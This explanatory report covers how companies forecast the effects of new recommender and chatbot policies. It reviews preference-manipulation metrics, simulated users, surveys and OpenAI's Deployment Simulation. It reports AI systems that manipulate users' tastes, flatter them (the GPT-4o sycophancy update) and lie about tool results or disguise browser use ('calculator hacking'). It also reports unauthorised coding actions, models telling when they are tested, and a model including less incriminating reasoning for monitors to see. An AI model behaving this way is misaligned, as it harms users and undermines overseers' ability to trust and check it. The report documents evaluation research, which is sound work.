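To forecast what a new policy would do to existing users, Carroll and colleagues continue each logged history with simulated steps:

1. Give the network a user's logged slates and choices, and get its estimate of their next preferences.
2. Let the new policy pick the next slate from the same history.
3. Draw a choice at random, using the predicted probabilities for that slate.
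4. Add the slate and the simulated choice to the history, and return to step 1 until the forecast is long enough.
5. Repeat the whole simulation many times and average the estimated preferences at each step.

For the policy that always shows B, the simulated share of hooked users would follow the true path, reaching 95% by the fifth visit. The method multiplies no importance weights, so its variance does not explode with the horizon. It can also learn from the many users who saw B two or three times in a row. But the evaluator has to assume that the pattern in short runs of B continues in long ones.

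Existing users may already have changed under the old policy, so a forecast that starts from today can miss some of the harm. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would change under the new policy. In their tests, the third network's predictions were somewhat less accurate than those of the other networks.

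### Judging engagement when tastes can move

A company that simulated the always-B policy would see B's click rate rise from 0.20 to 0.40 and might call that a success. Ordinary engagement measures don't account for changes in preference, so a system that completely replaced a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change. They name some changes that they are fairly willing to trust, called safe shifts, and measure how far a policy departs from them:

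D = Σ_t E[ u_t · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t ].

Here x_t is the item the user picks under the new policy, u_t is their taste under that policy, and u_t^safe is the taste they would have had under the safe shift. D is large when people enjoy what they pick only because the policy has changed their tastes.

One version of u_t^safe is the user's initial preferences. Suppose a user starts calm and becomes hooked under always-B. Once hooked, they click on B at a rate of 0.40, but with their initial preferences they would have clicked at 0.15, so the policy is 0.25 away from the safe shift. This measure counts every change in preferences against the policy, including changes the user would welcome, so optimising it alone would mean trying to keep users' preferences from changing.

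The other version accounts for tastes changing anyway. Ideally it would use the preferences someone would develop with access to all content and the capacity to take it in. Nobody can collect such data, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the preferences people would develop under a recommender that shows items at random. They call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

A random feed also changes users' preferences, though. If it showed A and B equally often, half of its users would end up hooked and B's click rate would be 0.275, so always-B would be only 0.125 from the safe shift. The measure would leave out half of the change because half of the catalogue is sensational. Adding more sensational videos to the catalogue would make a company's recommender look safer.

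Neither initial nor natural preferences are an adequate standard alone, so Carroll and colleagues add together the user's current engagement, engagement judged by initial preferences, and engagement judged by natural preferences, with equal weights. They describe the sum as a hedge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that no better formula will solve the problem. It compares eight definitions of good behaviour towards people whose preferences can change, and finds that each either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

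### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences to check an estimate against them. Each simulated taste is an angle on a circle. Users start near 130° and drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, following a model adapted from economics. They choose more consistently when their taste is near 80°, and much more so near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their tastes towards those angles.

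The log had 10,000 ten-step sequences, and 7,500 of them were for training. In half the sequences, each slate concentrated on one randomly chosen type of content. In the other half, the recommender showed an even mix of all types 80% of the time and a concentrated slate otherwise.

Before testing the learned model, the researchers trained recommenders directly on the simulated users. A myopic policy maximised engagement at the current step. A reinforcement learning (RL) policy maximised total engagement over the whole sequence, so it could raise that total by shifting users' preferences early on. They also trained a version of each on the three-part sum, which penalises unsafe shifts. The table gives each policy's true score.

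| Policy | Current engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL policy beat the myopic one on engagement by shifting most users' preferences to one part of the circle. The items those users picked had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. This policy would have won an A/B test on engagement. Penalising the shift removed most of it but reduced the RL policy's engagement by about 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" that Carroll and colleagues describe.

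A company would have only the learned model to score policies with, and might have to train them in it too. The next table compares the model's estimates with the true values for RL policies trained on the true users and for those trained inside the model.

| RL policy | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
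| Same, penalised | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained in the learned model | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Same, penalised | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

In both pairs, the model correctly ranked the penalised policy far above the unpenalised one. This is the main evidence that a learned model could detect a manipulative recommender before launch. However, the model failed on close comparisons, reversing the order of the two penalised policies.

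The model's errors were also much larger for the unpenalised policies. It overestimated their sums by 41% and 113%, while its estimates for the penalised policies were within about 7% of the truth. For the RL policy trained on true users, the distance from initial preferences was 7.57 (7.49 plus 0.08), but the model estimated 4.30, which is more than 40% too low. A forecast of a large shift is therefore worth acting on, but a forecast of a small shift under an aggressive policy is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

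Carroll and colleagues do not report estimates for the myopic policy, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have ranked it above the unpenalised RL policy. Their true values, 9.69 against 6.33, differ by only slightly more than the model's error on the RL policy.

### Where the model has to guess

One would expect these lopsided errors if the model were extrapolating. A policy that steers people to one region has to show similar content again and again, and the log had almost no sequences like that. In the half with concentrated slates, the chance that all ten slates in a sequence centred within 60° of any given direction was about 1 in 27,000, so the 5,000 sequences probably included none. Carroll and colleagues did not test this explanation. They warn that the network must generalise to histories it never saw in training, and their hope that it can depends on real logs coming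 from many diverse policies.

Even so, this log suited the method better than most commercial logs would, because every sequence came from a recommender that ignored the user and chose largely at random. The model also did well at forecasting how preferences would evolve under a fully random recommender, but half the log came from a policy that behaved exactly like that recommender on 80% of steps.

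The effect of a new tactic such as message C is even harder to forecast, because the log has no histories that include it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which models viewing choices on Netflix, has the same limit. Its baseline model learns each title's characteristics from what viewers chose, so it cannot forecast the effect of titles not yet on the platform.

The assumed choice rule can also be wrong in ways that can't be detected from any log. Suppose the evaluator believes that hooked users click on B at 0.50 and on A at 0.03, when the true rates are 0.40 and 0.05. The network can match every click rate in the log by dividing the true share of hooked users by 1.4, for example estimating 43% instead of 60% after one showing of B. It would correctly forecast a long-run click rate of 0.40 under always-B, but would estimate that 71% of users were hooked when all of them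 were.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can lead to identical choices. When they gave the network a moderately wrong value of β, its estimates stayed close to the best achievable, but larger errors made them worse. Wrong rules usually predicted held-out choices less well, so a company could notice them by checking those predictions. That check would not catch the mistake in the feed, where the wrong rule fits the clicks perfectly.

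They consider some assumption about the choice rule almost unavoidable, because learning the rule and the preference changes together requires other strong assumptions. A company could avoid the choice rule by forecasting only behaviour, but it would then have no estimate of preferences with which to judge the change.

Stable differences between people can also look like change. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* describes this as a long-standing problem in economics. Past choices may cause later ones, or both may reflect a fixed taste that the researcher can't see. Suppose a feed shows either A or B to users whose tastes never change. A fifth of them are fans who click on B at a rate of 0.40, and the rest click on it at 0.15. The system identifies the fans using records missing from the log, and it shows B on 80% of fans' visits and 5% of everyone else's. Users who saw B last time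 would click on the next B at 0.40, compared with 0.26 for users who saw A last time. A model trained on this log would wrongly predict that showing B increases people's preference for it.

Random exploration removes this illusion, because fans and others then see B equally often. Logging all the information the system used to make its choices also removes it, because the model can then account for that information.

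### A benchmark for manipulation

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) also uses simulated users, to test whether recommenders get more clicks by understanding people better or by exploiting them. Its framework, Mirror, first shows each simulated user every item alone and records the probability of a click. It treats these probabilities as the user's initial preferences. Mirror then trains a recommender on simulated logs, lets it interact with the users, and compares the results with those initial preferences.

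One of its measures, the manipulation score, compares a ranked list with the same items in order of initial preference:

exp( max[(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0] + max[(C − C₀)/(C + C₀), 0] ).

C is the click rate on the list, F is the share of clicks that go to favourites, and C₀ and F₀ are the same quantities for the list ordered by preference. The score is 1 for a list that neither raises clicks nor lowers the favourites' share. A second measure, also called preference shift, compares a user's ranked list of favourites before and after the interactions. It ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different list.

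In a simulated choice between forms of transport, showing a slow, cheap option next to a slower, more expensive one raised the click rate only from 0.256 to 0.264. But the share of clicks going to the user's favourite, which was faster and more expensive than the cheap option, fell from 50% to 24%. Marketers call this shift the decoy effect.

Two of the four experiments simulated users with models trained on real logs. One modelled web searchers who saw pages of five results. Ranking by initial preference had a click rate of 0.196, with 84% of clicks on favourites. Trying every order and choosing the one with the most predicted clicks had a click rate of 0.232, with 55% on favourites. The other experiment modelled players choosing items in a NetEase game. An RL policy that maximised clicks had a click rate of 0.55, compared with 0.44 for ranking by initial preference, but only 57% of its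 clicks were on favourites, compared with nearly 100%.

These experiments tested models of users, though Zhu and colleagues conclude from them that recommenders can manipulate "real users". The policies they call most manipulative were the ones that optimised against those models. A policy that picks the best of 120 possible orders by predicted clicks will tend to pick orders whose clicks the model overestimates, so part of the gain may come from the model's errors and not from people's weaknesses. In the game, even the policy that ranked by initial preference produced a preference shift of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for RL, so most of the measured shift did not depend on trying to raise clicks. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), the published version of the study, is a little more careful, saying that a high click rate does not "necessarily" reflect a better understanding of users.

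A more robust finding is that when the click-maximising policy supplied more of the training data, all the ranking models in the search experiment got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. A recommender trained on a manipulative system's logs can therefore pick up its tactics without anyone intending it.

### Checks against real people

Recent user simulators often use language models to play customers. *UserArena* (2026) compared eight simulators with a shopping platform's live A/B test of two ranking policies, using 10,000 simulated users. All eight correctly predicted the direction of the change in click rate. The best recovered 71% of its size, five recovered less than 30%, and simulators based on GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna overstated it by factors of 1.6 and 2.2. One A/B test is too few to rank the simulators, but the spread shows how much a forecast can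 depend on the choice of simulator.

*SimGym* (2026) ran a broader test on 50 storefront changes that one e-commerce platform had already tried on real shoppers. Its simulated shoppers browse the live pages, and their behavior agreed strongly with the observed changes in how often people added items to their carts. *AlignUSER* (2026) describes a similar comparison with 55 past A/B tests on a food platform, using the number of pages visited. In the *UserArena* test, the AlignUSER simulator recovered only 2% of the change in clicks. These comparisons measure how shoppers respond to a change, but not whether their tastes shift.

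Some simulated users appear to change their preferences. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model users browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films, and they began to rate those genres more highly, particularly after 20 pages. This resembles a known effect in people, who often grow to like what they see repeatedly. But nobody put real viewers through the same 50 pages, so the result can't show whether people's ratings would change as much or as quickly.

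The closest test against real people measured changes in beliefs rather than preferences. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six language models with 391 participants in the United Kingdom, who gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Each model simulated individual participants from their demographic and personality data. Given a participant's actual starting view, five of the six models showed no systematic bias in the direction of the final view, though their errors for individuals varied widely. When the models also had to predict the starting view, all six failed to reproduce people's changes.

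All six also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. A simulator with these faults would understate the rare, large shifts that matter most for manipulation, and could not identify which of two messages was more persuasive.

Click logs rarely record people's initial preferences, so a company would have to ask about them or, like Carroll and colleagues, infer them. To test a forecast of preference shifts properly, the company would need to know how the same people's preferences changed over the following months. Google's long-running ad experiments measured that kind of change in people's willingness to click.

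## What if the log records clicks but not harm?

Suppose the company solves every problem described so far and can forecast clicks perfectly. It learns that always showing the sensational video B would bring 0.40 clicks per visit in the long run, compared with 0.112 under the old policy. Because the log records only clicks, the company would then launch the new policy, which leaves every visitor hooked.

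Every estimator described so far returns an average of the logged reward. If manipulation raises that reward, the manipulative policy will rank higher under a more accurate estimate. For example, correcting the one-step estimate for the change in visitors doubles the score of always-B, the policy that most needs scrutiny.

The log doesn't record whether visitors later regret their clicks, so it can't show whether launching always-B would hurt them. Suppose a click counts as +1 if the visitor is later glad of it and −1 if they regret it, and assume for simplicity that nobody regrets a click under the old policy. If visitors regret a share g of their clicks under always-B, its value to them is 0.40 × (1 − 2g), which is below the old policy's 0.112 when g is above 0.36. The click log is consistent with any g from 0 to 1.

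### Two stories behind the same clicks

"Hooked" only means that a visitor clicks on B at a rate of 0.40. In one story, B is a lurid but accurate series about corruption in city hall. People need an episode or two to follow the plot, then look forward to the next one and recommend it to friends. In the other, B ends on cliffhangers and appears late at night. People resist at first, give in after a few showings, and then watch most nights while meaning to stop. Both stories can have the same click rates and the same chance of becoming hooked, so they produce the same log, and more visits would not help tell them apart.

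To measure harm, the company could ask viewers whether they want more videos like B, or ask them a month later whether they regret the time they spent watching. In research on bandit algorithms, "regret" usually means what the platform lost by choosing a worse action, but *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines it as what the user lost by following the recommendation.

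Or the company could withdraw B from some randomly chosen viewers for a month and then offer it back. Fans of the series would probably accept, while some late-night viewers might be glad it was gone. If viewers missed B during the break, that would prove little, since people also miss habits they are trying to quit.

Long-term usage figures sometimes reveal harm that short-term figures don't. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collect evidence from published sources, leaked documents and a workshop with staff of seven platforms. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in three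 weeks, but within three months watch time had recovered and grown. Usage figures reveal this kind of harm only if it eventually drives people away, so they would not reveal a policy that keeps people watching unhappily.

### A live test can share the fault

An A/B test scored on clicks would also pick always-B. Even if it kept the same people on each policy for months and measured the 0.40 directly, the company would be just as wrong about what the number means. Recruiting new participants helps only if researchers measure something besides clicks and follow people for long enough. Researchers can choose what to measure before a trial starts, but an old log contains only what someone decided to record at the time.

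OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 after it passed a live test. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

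Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of relevant evidence:

- **Offline evaluations**, which here means fixed test sets for skills such as coding and for personality, generally looked good.
- **A/B tests** with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some thought it felt "slightly off", but they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

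No pre-launch check measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The update had also added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then scored the model partly on the kind of rating that training had rewarded. An off-policy estimate of thumbs-up ratings from old chats would have measured the same thing, so even a perfect estimate would have repeated the mistake. Unlike a click, a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, but replacing clicks with these ratings is not enough if people give them in the moment.

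OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let volunteers try some versions early, and block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and neither gives the size or results of the A/B tests. The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but it was vague, and nobody has reported how often such unease is a false alarm.

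### When people engage with what they say they don't want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, that compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which ranked by predicted engagement, would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

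Readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, and its selection left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site, so a company judging it by time spent would have missed readers' dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

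For most tweets, engagement was a fair guide to what people said they wanted, but the two diverged in one category. That is still a problem for off-policy evaluation, because a new policy can show more tweets from that category. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit measured their immediate reactions to tweets, not lasting effects.

Milli and colleagues also reranked each person's tweets by stated preference. The new order contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen existing political loyalties, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

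### Whose preferences should count

Asking people what they want gives a clear standard only if the policy does not change their answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this at first, a score of −100, but once converted he would rate each further conspiracy video +100. If a system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him breaks even over two steps and is the best choice over three or more.

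Judging by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but only if someone recorded them before he changed. If he was already a believer when they were recorded, the same rule favours keeping him one, and even converting him back if he loses interest. The rule can also hurt people whose original wishes were unwise. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this initial ambition pushes him into a life that makes him miserable.

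A more cautious rule would allow influence only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this rule. We can't determine mathematically which rule is right, because the same numbers can describe a change that most people would welcome, just as the same clicks fit both stories about video B.

The timing of a survey therefore matters, because if the company asks about B after six months of always-B, it is asking people the policy has already changed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest asking people in advance, for example, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. A disagreement between the two answers would identify a case for someone to examine, though it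 would not show which answer to trust. They caution that platforms have a financial conflict of interest over some of these wishes and that following others may be unethical.

### What would count as manipulation

Nor do researchers agree on what manipulation is. Their definitions differ on three points that determine what a company would have to record.

Some definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to intend the influence. A weaker one requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues propose that an AI system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An evaluator can't establish that from clicks and would need to study the system itself. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes alternatives, such as attributing the designers' intention to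 the system or asking whether the designers could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence law.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips are manipulative even though covertness is a poor test for them. Message C is a guilt trip that many visitors would see through, so it might not count as manipulation under a strict covertness test. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

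One proposal is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Off-policy evaluation estimates counterfactuals like this, but it would need a logged measure of how well off people are. *Manipulation and the AI Act* counts staying on a platform when one doesn't want to as a harm, even if the only loss on a given day is undone laundry, because the lost time can add up to years. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that this would include software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn.

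### Scoring the log on survey answers

The obvious reply is to log a better reward. If the feed sometimes asks visitors whether they are glad they saw a video, the company can link each answer to the record of that showing and use it in place of the click. The estimators work as before, except that most records have no answer. The evaluator therefore also divides by the probability q that a visitor was asked and answered:

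(1/n) Σ wᵢ × (oᵢ/qᵢ) × sᵢ,

where s is the answer's score and o is 1 if there is an answer and 0 if not. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, combine the two kinds of probability in this way for ranked recommendations. In their experiments, this beat other estimators even as the bias in which rewards were observed grew.

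Platforms already survey viewers about videos. TikTok asks some viewers whether they liked a recent video or found it inappropriate. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts who will respond, so that answers from people who rarely respond get more weight. After TikTok added the predicted survey answers to its ranking, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos to rate, on a five-point scale, how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

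Answers are scarce, however. If the feed shows the question on 5% of visits and a fifth of those visitors respond, one visit in 100 produces an answer. The company then needs roughly 100 times as many visits for the same precision, and importance weighting raises that number further.

The correction also fails if people's feelings affect whether they respond. Suppose 1,000 people receive the survey about B. Of the 500 who are glad they saw B, 20% answer, and of the 500 who regret it, 5% answer. The company gets 100 positive answers and 25 negative ones, so 80% of the answers are positive even though only 50% of the recipients are glad they saw B. Weighting would fix this if the evaluator knew the two response rates. But a model that predicts responses from a person's history and the video's features can't separate the groups if they are alike in both. People who have left the feed don't receive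 the survey.

Companies often fill gaps in survey data by predicting everyone's answers. One platform in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that such predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation. If the predictions rely on clicks and watch time, scoring a policy on predicted answers partly scores it on engagement again. Workshop participants also often got significantly different results from "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

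A question asked right after a video also comes too early to record later regret. Surveys about life satisfaction or well-being could detect harm that develops slowly, but Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A live experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. A log would need data from far more people, because the importance weights multiply over a month of visits.

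An average of survey answers, like an average of clicks, can hide harm to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most viewers but not for someone with an eating disorder. That person may not answer the survey, and if they did, their answer would barely change the average.

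## What does replaying old conversations through a new language model show?

Surveys reach few users and often come too early to record regret, but a chatbot's log contains the full text of every exchange. A company can judge whether a reply is manipulative by reading it, without waiting for anyone to complain. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, released in June 2026, does this for unreleased models by giving them the opening parts of real past conversations and checking their replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on successive versions of GPT-5.

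### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the reply and everything after it.
2. Give this opening, called a prefix, to the candidate model and generate the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
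4. Have a judge, which is another language model with fixed instructions, label each new reply. The share of replies it flags in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge over real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they should log off and see their friends more. The current model wished them a good evening, but the candidate replies that it will be lonely without them. The judge should flag the candidate's reply as emotional reliance, which covers encouraging harmful dependency or manipulating the user. If the judge flags 20 of 200,000 candidate replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 2.

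Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier versions. OpenAI first removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes temporary chats, enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files.

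### Simulating the tools

A model that works as an agent also runs commands, edits files and searches the web. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harms the test should forecast, such as leaking data. The researchers therefore had another language model stand in for the tools and write the response that each command would have produced. They gave this simulator four aids:

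- The original conversation, so that an identical command can get the same result, including any failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands.
- A database of past commands and their responses.
- Read-only access to network services.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of its simulator on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A separate model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of its four aids and 49.5% when it had all four, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Even if a simulator passes this test, the candidate model may misbehave more or less often than it would with real tools. When the paper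 simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the misbehavior rates only just fell within the error bars of the real ones.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, uses conversations that earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues compared it with the simulation on nine categories of disallowed content across three launches, which gave 27 changes in rate to predict. In 13 of these, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%).

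Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where successive models all had perfect scores, so the test could not predict any change. Without those cases, the simulation got nine of ten right and Challenging Prompts seven. A company also doesn't know before launch which rates will move by that much. Over all 27 changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts 16.

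OpenAI reports that the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation exists because some misbehaviours are far more common than others, which a company would already know from the previous model.

A more demanding baseline is to predict that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight.

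The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The table gives some of the better and worse forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
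| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation had forecast. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. This behaviour was 21 times more common than forecast.

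To find the source of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This gave the simulation the right prefixes, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the different software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed.

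OpenAI has kept using the method while revising it. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report for that model, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. By July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave estimates that were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

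A simulation of internal coding work predicted more serious unauthorised actions from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI ran all these checks itself, and outsiders can't repeat them without the private conversations.

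### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Any pre-launch check would be unreliable if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests. Many of the traditional tests have obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions.

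The model's written reasoning discussed how someone would grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from traditional tests for misaligned behaviour. The rate in simulated conversations was much closer to the real one. Starting simulations with real conversations therefore seems to remove most of the cues that the model is being tested, at least in chat, though a model could still recognise a test without writing that down.

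### Using public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations. It contains anonymised chats from people who agreed to their release in return for free access to ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations, regenerated the last reply in each with five OpenAI models, and compared the rates in 19 categories with rates from private data.

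The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a real rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Some misbehaviours are thousands of times more common than others, so the predictions are accurate enough to separate the common ones from the rare. They are less useful for choosing between two models. Williams and colleagues found that using WildChat conversations to pick the better of two models in a category gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

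Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. WildChat is also a poor source for studying dependence on a chatbot, which probably takes longer to develop.

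Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error factor for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for replies that conceal uncertainty, where the evidence may appear only in the reasoning.

### What the simulation measures that replay and IPS do not

Replay and IPS use people's responses to what the old system showed them. Deployment Simulation discards the old reply and whatever the user wrote next. Its estimate is

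(1/n) Σ g(xᵢ, ãᵢ),

where xᵢ is a logged prefix, ãᵢ is the candidate's new reply to it, and g is 1 if the judge flags that reply and 0 if not. This resembles the direct method, with a judge's label in place of a predicted response from the user. The estimate needs no importance weights, so its variance doesn't grow as the new model becomes less like the old one.

A tactic that the old model never used can therefore appear in the test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers generated GPT-5.1's replies to GPT-5's conversations and found that their audit would have caught this behaviour before release. It is the only new misbehaviour they know of from these launches, so it is limited evidence of what the audit can find. A similar audit might have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update that passed its A/B test.

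For the feed, the company decided how often to show the guilt message C and lacked only its click rate. A chatbot picks up the habit of using guilt in training, without anyone deciding how often it should, so even that share is unknown before launch. Deployment Simulation can estimate how often the new model uses a tactic, but not how the tactic affects people. If 30 in 100,000 replies beg a departing user to stay, the forecast would be the same whether those users stayed for another hour, laughed it off or closed the app for good.

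The judge also makes mistakes, and these matter most for rare behaviour. If 10 in 100,000 replies are manipulative and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, about half of its flags will be false. Comparing the forecast with real conversations after release does not expose these errors, because the same judge labels both, so the two can match closely even when the flags are wrong. For some categories, the judge also relies on the candidate's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

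### The miss on emotional reliance

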